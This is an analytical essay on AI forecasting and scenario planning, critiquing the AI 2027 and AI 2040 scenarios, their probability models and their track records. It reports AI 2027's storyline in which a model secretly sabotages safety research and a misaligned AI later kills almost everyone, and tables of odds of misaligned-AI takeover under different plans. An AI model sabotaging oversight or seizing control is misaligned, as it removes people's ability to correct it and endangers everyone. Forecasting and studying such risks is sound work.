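J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenarios with forecasts in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Planners first write several contrasting long-range scenarios. For each, they list what should happen in the next year or two if the world is heading that way, then turn the list into a cluster of questions with definite answers. Forecasters put probabilities on the questions and update them as news arrives. The forecasts in a cluster can together show which scenario is becoming more likely, though each provides little information by itself.

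Suppose a planner gives rapid progress 20% and slower progress 80%. She expects some milestone by the end of next year with probability 80% in the rapid case and 20% in the slower one. If it happens, her probability for rapid progress rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

If she had thought the milestone equally likely in both scenarios, she would have learned nothing from its arrival about which one she was in. Finding questions that distinguish between scenarios is the hard part of the method, and it depends on the causal stories that scenario planners are good at writing.

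Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, tried something similar at a two-day workshop in 2023. About 20 forecasters and specialists took four AI scenarios for 2030, listed the developments that would lead towards each, and wrote forecasting questions about the most important ones. The median forecast probability that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as authoritative.

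One of the workshop's stories shows why it is better to score separate questions than whole narratives. In the story, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025, and the actual release came that August. But the story also puts China at least five years behind, while China's best models are now some months behind.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study (METR, 2025). In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters gave conditional probabilities for the steps of a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, so that a reader could see at which step two people disagree.

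*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* favours conditional questions for another reason: a decision-maker cannot tell from a bare 20% whether her actions would change it. It also recommends "reassessment triggers", such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. A trigger resembles a question in a cluster, except that nobody has to forecast it, so it gives no warning before it happens.

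### How good are the forecasts?

All this is of little use if the numbers are inaccurate. The research group Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025 from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The first three rows of the table cover benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI.

| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
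| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good for a year of rapid change. The revenue forecast was poor, even though the forecasters mostly expected AI to progress quickly (half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030).

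The survey also included yes-or-no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. Those medians have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to all three, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

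Other forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

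The pattern continued in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP panelists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

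These misses are correlated. If AI progress as a whole is faster than expected, forecasts about olympiads, hacking and revenue will all be too low, so dozens of resolved questions may amount to only a few independent tests. A planner could reasonably treat the published probabilities of rapid progress as too low, though the size of the correction would be a guess.

Sceptics of long-range numerical forecasts also object that skill at forecasting one year ahead may not carry over to unprecedented events decades away. The AI Digest survey gives them some support. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected them later. A year of scoring therefore could not show which group had the better view of the long run, which is what a planner choosing between AI scenarios wants to know.

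Few studies have tested forecasts over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published one in 2023, scoring forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Some skill at long-range forecasting is therefore possible. But both subjects change slowly and have a long history to learn from, while superhuman AI has no history that forecasters can use.

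Very small probabilities are the least trustworthy. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million among people who had to answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The institute is now testing how much these differences in format affect LEAP. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability is above one in a thousand, the format of the question could decide whether anyone takes it.

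## How AI 2027 and AI 2040 combine a story with probabilities

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, combines a story with numerical forecasts. Published in April 2025, it describes superhuman AI arriving within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now heads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the scenario. His co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

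In the AI 2027 story, AI agents improve through 2025 and 2026 and begin to speed up AI research. China steals the weights of the best model from a fictional American company, OpenBrain. During 2027 AI takes over coding and then the rest of AI research. It reaches superintelligence about a year after taking over coding. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the newest model is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee decides to continue, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

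The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period until they reached the end, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They finished the race ending first. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, Lifland said they thought this ending more likely, but added another because they wanted to work out what success would involve and feared that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were.

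The foreword says "Our goal is predictive accuracy", but also that the story depicts "one of many possible futures". Lifland reconciles the two by explaining that a vague claim is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people something definite to dispute. On the largest questions (timing, whether the AI is misaligned, how far the government gets involved), the team wrote what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew to be improbable. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

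The numerical forecasts are in separate supplements, and their connection to the story varies. The team used the figures for computing power in the story with little change. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and gave the fictional AI the most likely one. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning. The team kept the story's dates because moving them to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. By publication, the year in the story no longer matched its lead author's own forecast.

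### The most likely year and the median year

Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median falls in 2029, so she can honestly set a story in 2027 while thinking superhuman AI is 65% likely to arrive later.

AI 2027 was in much the same position. Most of its authors had a mode of 2027 or close to it. They take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the project began and 2028 at publication, when Lifland's was 2031.

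Lifland defends the choice by arguing that it is fair to set a scenario in the modal year if that year falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The invented forecaster's 2027 meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet when the title names a year and the medians appear elsewhere, and the authors didn't add a plain statement about modes and medians to the foreword until November 2025.

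By then the distinction had begun to matter, because the team's medians were moving later and the press was covering the change. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, listed mistakes in that coverage. The *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the team was once confident of 2027. Several outlets had compared the old mode with new medians, or had attributed to Kokotajlo a forecast on the project's website that used Lifland's settings. The team admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently.

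Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the mode of 2027 makes the delay look like three and a half years, an error of about a year. But the papers were right that he had changed his mind. Lifland had too, moving his median from 2031 to January 2035.

Some of Lifland's change came from faults in the original model. One version projected the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

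4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches infinity in under four years wherever it starts. A computational physicist who examined the code pointed this out and noted that the 10% had no uncertainty attached. Another user changed the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for the arrival of a superhuman coder was still in 2026. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. Much of the probability graph's shape came from one assumption, although the graph had looked to readers like a measure of everything the authors didn't know.

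### Choosing the likeliest next step

A further problem is that a story written period by period will probably differ from what happens, even if its author judges every step correctly. If the most likely outcome at each of ten points has a 70% chance, given what has gone before, the path that follows it every time has a probability of 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 2.8%. No other single path is as likely. A particular path with three surprises, for example, has a probability of only 0.7<sup>7</sup> × 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.2%. But there are 120 such paths, and together they have a 27% chance. The author should therefore expect about three surprises without being able to say which.

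A writer who always picks the most likely event will never include a rare shock. If a war, a crash or a drastic new law has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the most likely outcome each month is that it doesn't happen. But the chance that it happens at least once in 24 months is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or 52%.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares the scenario's general expectations, including the strong chance that everyone dies, but calls it "unrealistically smooth". It compares the scenario's method to planning a building project by imagining each stage going normally. Surprises can delay a project by more than they can speed it up. If each of five stages has a 40% chance of taking six months, a 30% chance of taking three and a 30% chance of taking eighteen, the most likely durations add up to 30 months, but the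 average total is 43.5 months. The commentary predicted that people would look back on AI 2027 as too fast, because something unlikely would have happened on the way.

Lifland, who used the 3% example, says that the team tried to avoid this trap and probably should have included more strange events. But any specific shock is improbable, so critics can easily attack a scenario that includes one.

Which step is most likely also depends on how finely the writer divides the options. If an AI has a 30% chance of being well aligned and a 10% chance of having each of seven different bad goals, "well aligned" is the most likely of the eight options. But if the writer groups the bad goals into one option, that option is more likely, at 70%. The team generally settled the broad question first and then chose a specific version. This is sensible, but the plot still partly reflects how the team divided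 the possibilities.

The probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it, and AI 2027 describes only two, so 2.8% is not the probability of superhuman AI by 2027. An American company could automate its research without China stealing any weights, and the committee could vote differently or never meet. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps and arrives at 0.4%. A reader raised the same objection to that essay, citing what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy: with enough stages, anyone can make the probability of almost anything appear close to zero, partly by overlooking other ways of reaching a stage.

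Multiplication is still correct when every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, as the essay's are meant to be. The disagreement is then about whether the steps are necessary, and most of the steps in AI 2027 plainly are not. But the reply only shows that this is a bad argument against the outcome. It gives no estimate of how much probability the other paths add, which is why the story needed separate forecasts.

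### Slower than the story, then faster

The team's later forecasts concern several milestones, which news reports often run together:

- An **automated coder** is good enough that the leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027 is similar but somewhat stronger.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** is good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.
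- **Top-expert-dominating AI** is the team's current name for AGI in the sense given above.
- **Superintelligence** is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) was the first full assessment. It scored each numerical prediction by how fast reality had moved relative to the story, with 1 meaning on schedule. The overall score was about 0.65. The best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

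That 65% depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while averaging them individually gives 75%. The authors also graded their own predictions, although they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet. In July 2026 they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included. They also recorded a clear miss on the story's prediction that China would merge its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026.

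On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of AI progress by 1.7, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. They used a new estimate from METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a probability of under 4% to a multiplier that high by November.

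The lead is on one measure and does not make the earlier 75% wrong. It is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 times the lead would probably disappear. But this measure matters most to the plot, because faster research produces better AI researchers, which speed up research further.

The authors now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo gave that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors' estimates for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In the story, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027, so neither forecast means that the story is coming true on time.

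The under-4% figure also shows what a probability adds to a story. Suppose an analyst had been 80% confident in the team's model, and thought an acceleration this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After seeing the acceleration, she should lower her confidence in the model to 0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 35%. Someone who had only read the story would know that it no longer matched events on this point, but not how surprised to be.

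### AI 2040 as a recommendation

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a preferable future, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI would have fully automated AI research in 2030 without the deal. Under Plan A, governments check each other's data centres, companies publish nearly all their AI research, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The lead author, Thomas Larsen, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

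The authors call Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They recommend that governments adopt it, but the effects they describe are predictions of what would happen if governments did.

The predictions assume a signed agreement followed by a decade of sound American decisions. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America in the story "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and sometimes tries to thwart it. A government that adopted Plan A and carried it out with ordinary competence should therefore expect worse results than the story shows.

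AI 2040 takes the form of a story because of a test its team calls scenario scrutiny. The advocate of a policy tries to write a detailed, plausible account of the policy succeeding. If she needs an implausible event to get from one year to the next, or has to include side effects she had not mentioned, the policy is weaker than it looked. The team had already had this problem with AI 2027, when they tried to write a happy ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months. Lifland says they could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it realistic.

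The test can reveal problems with slowing down that a short policy paper could easily leave out. For example, companies would keep building data centres during a pause, so if the deal collapsed after several years, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times the computing power. Plan A addresses this by putting new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where the rival power could seize or destroy them if the deal failed.

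Passing the test shows that a route exists, which makes the scenario plausible in the mechanism sense. It doesn't show how probable the route is, and coherent detail tends to make a route seem more likely than it is. The former UK official Séb Krier objected that it is easy to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that this is very difficult, because ideas its writers liked often turned out to conflict with other parts of the plan. Consistency constrains a writer, but less than the response suggests when the same people propose the plan and write the story that tests it.

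Krier also complained that the format blurs description, prediction and recommendation. Richard Ngo, a consultant whom the project paid for criticism, called AI 2040 an optimistic forecast and said that readers can't tell which parts its authors want and which they included for realism. In 2040, for instance, humanity starts handing control to AIs. That could be the best future the authors can imagine, the best they consider achievable, or the one they think is easiest to sell. Many readers report the same difficulty in thezvi's survey of responses to the plan, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The authors concede that they "wish we could have done better here" and point to a supplement that sorts the assumptions, but the main story itself doesn't show which sentences are hopes and which are forecasts.

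### How likely the authors think Plan A is

Lifland's supplement "Comparing Possible Plans" gives odds for Plan A and its alternatives, and Hamamoto (2026) reproduces the table in *What Is AI 2040?*. The table shows the odds of each plan happening as a range across five authors. The other two columns are Lifland's median estimates for a plan that begins in early 2029.

| Plan | Odds of happening | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future |
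|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Plan S, a halt of at least several years, comes under "other". Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

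Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, give a higher range of 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". This looser description covers more futures and should therefore have a higher probability, so the two ranges need not conflict.

On either range, the authors expect that their plan will not be adopted. That would undermine a prediction, but a plan with a 10% chance of adoption can still be worth recommending. On Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.10 × (72 − 25), or 4.7 points. To gain as much from domestic regulation, campaigners would have to move about 24 points from Plan D to Plan C+. The better use of their effort depends on how far campaigning can shift each plan's odds, which the table does not show.

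All these estimates assume that a plan begins in early 2029, but as of November the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In their November update, they therefore ask AI companies to pause first, with an international agreement to follow.
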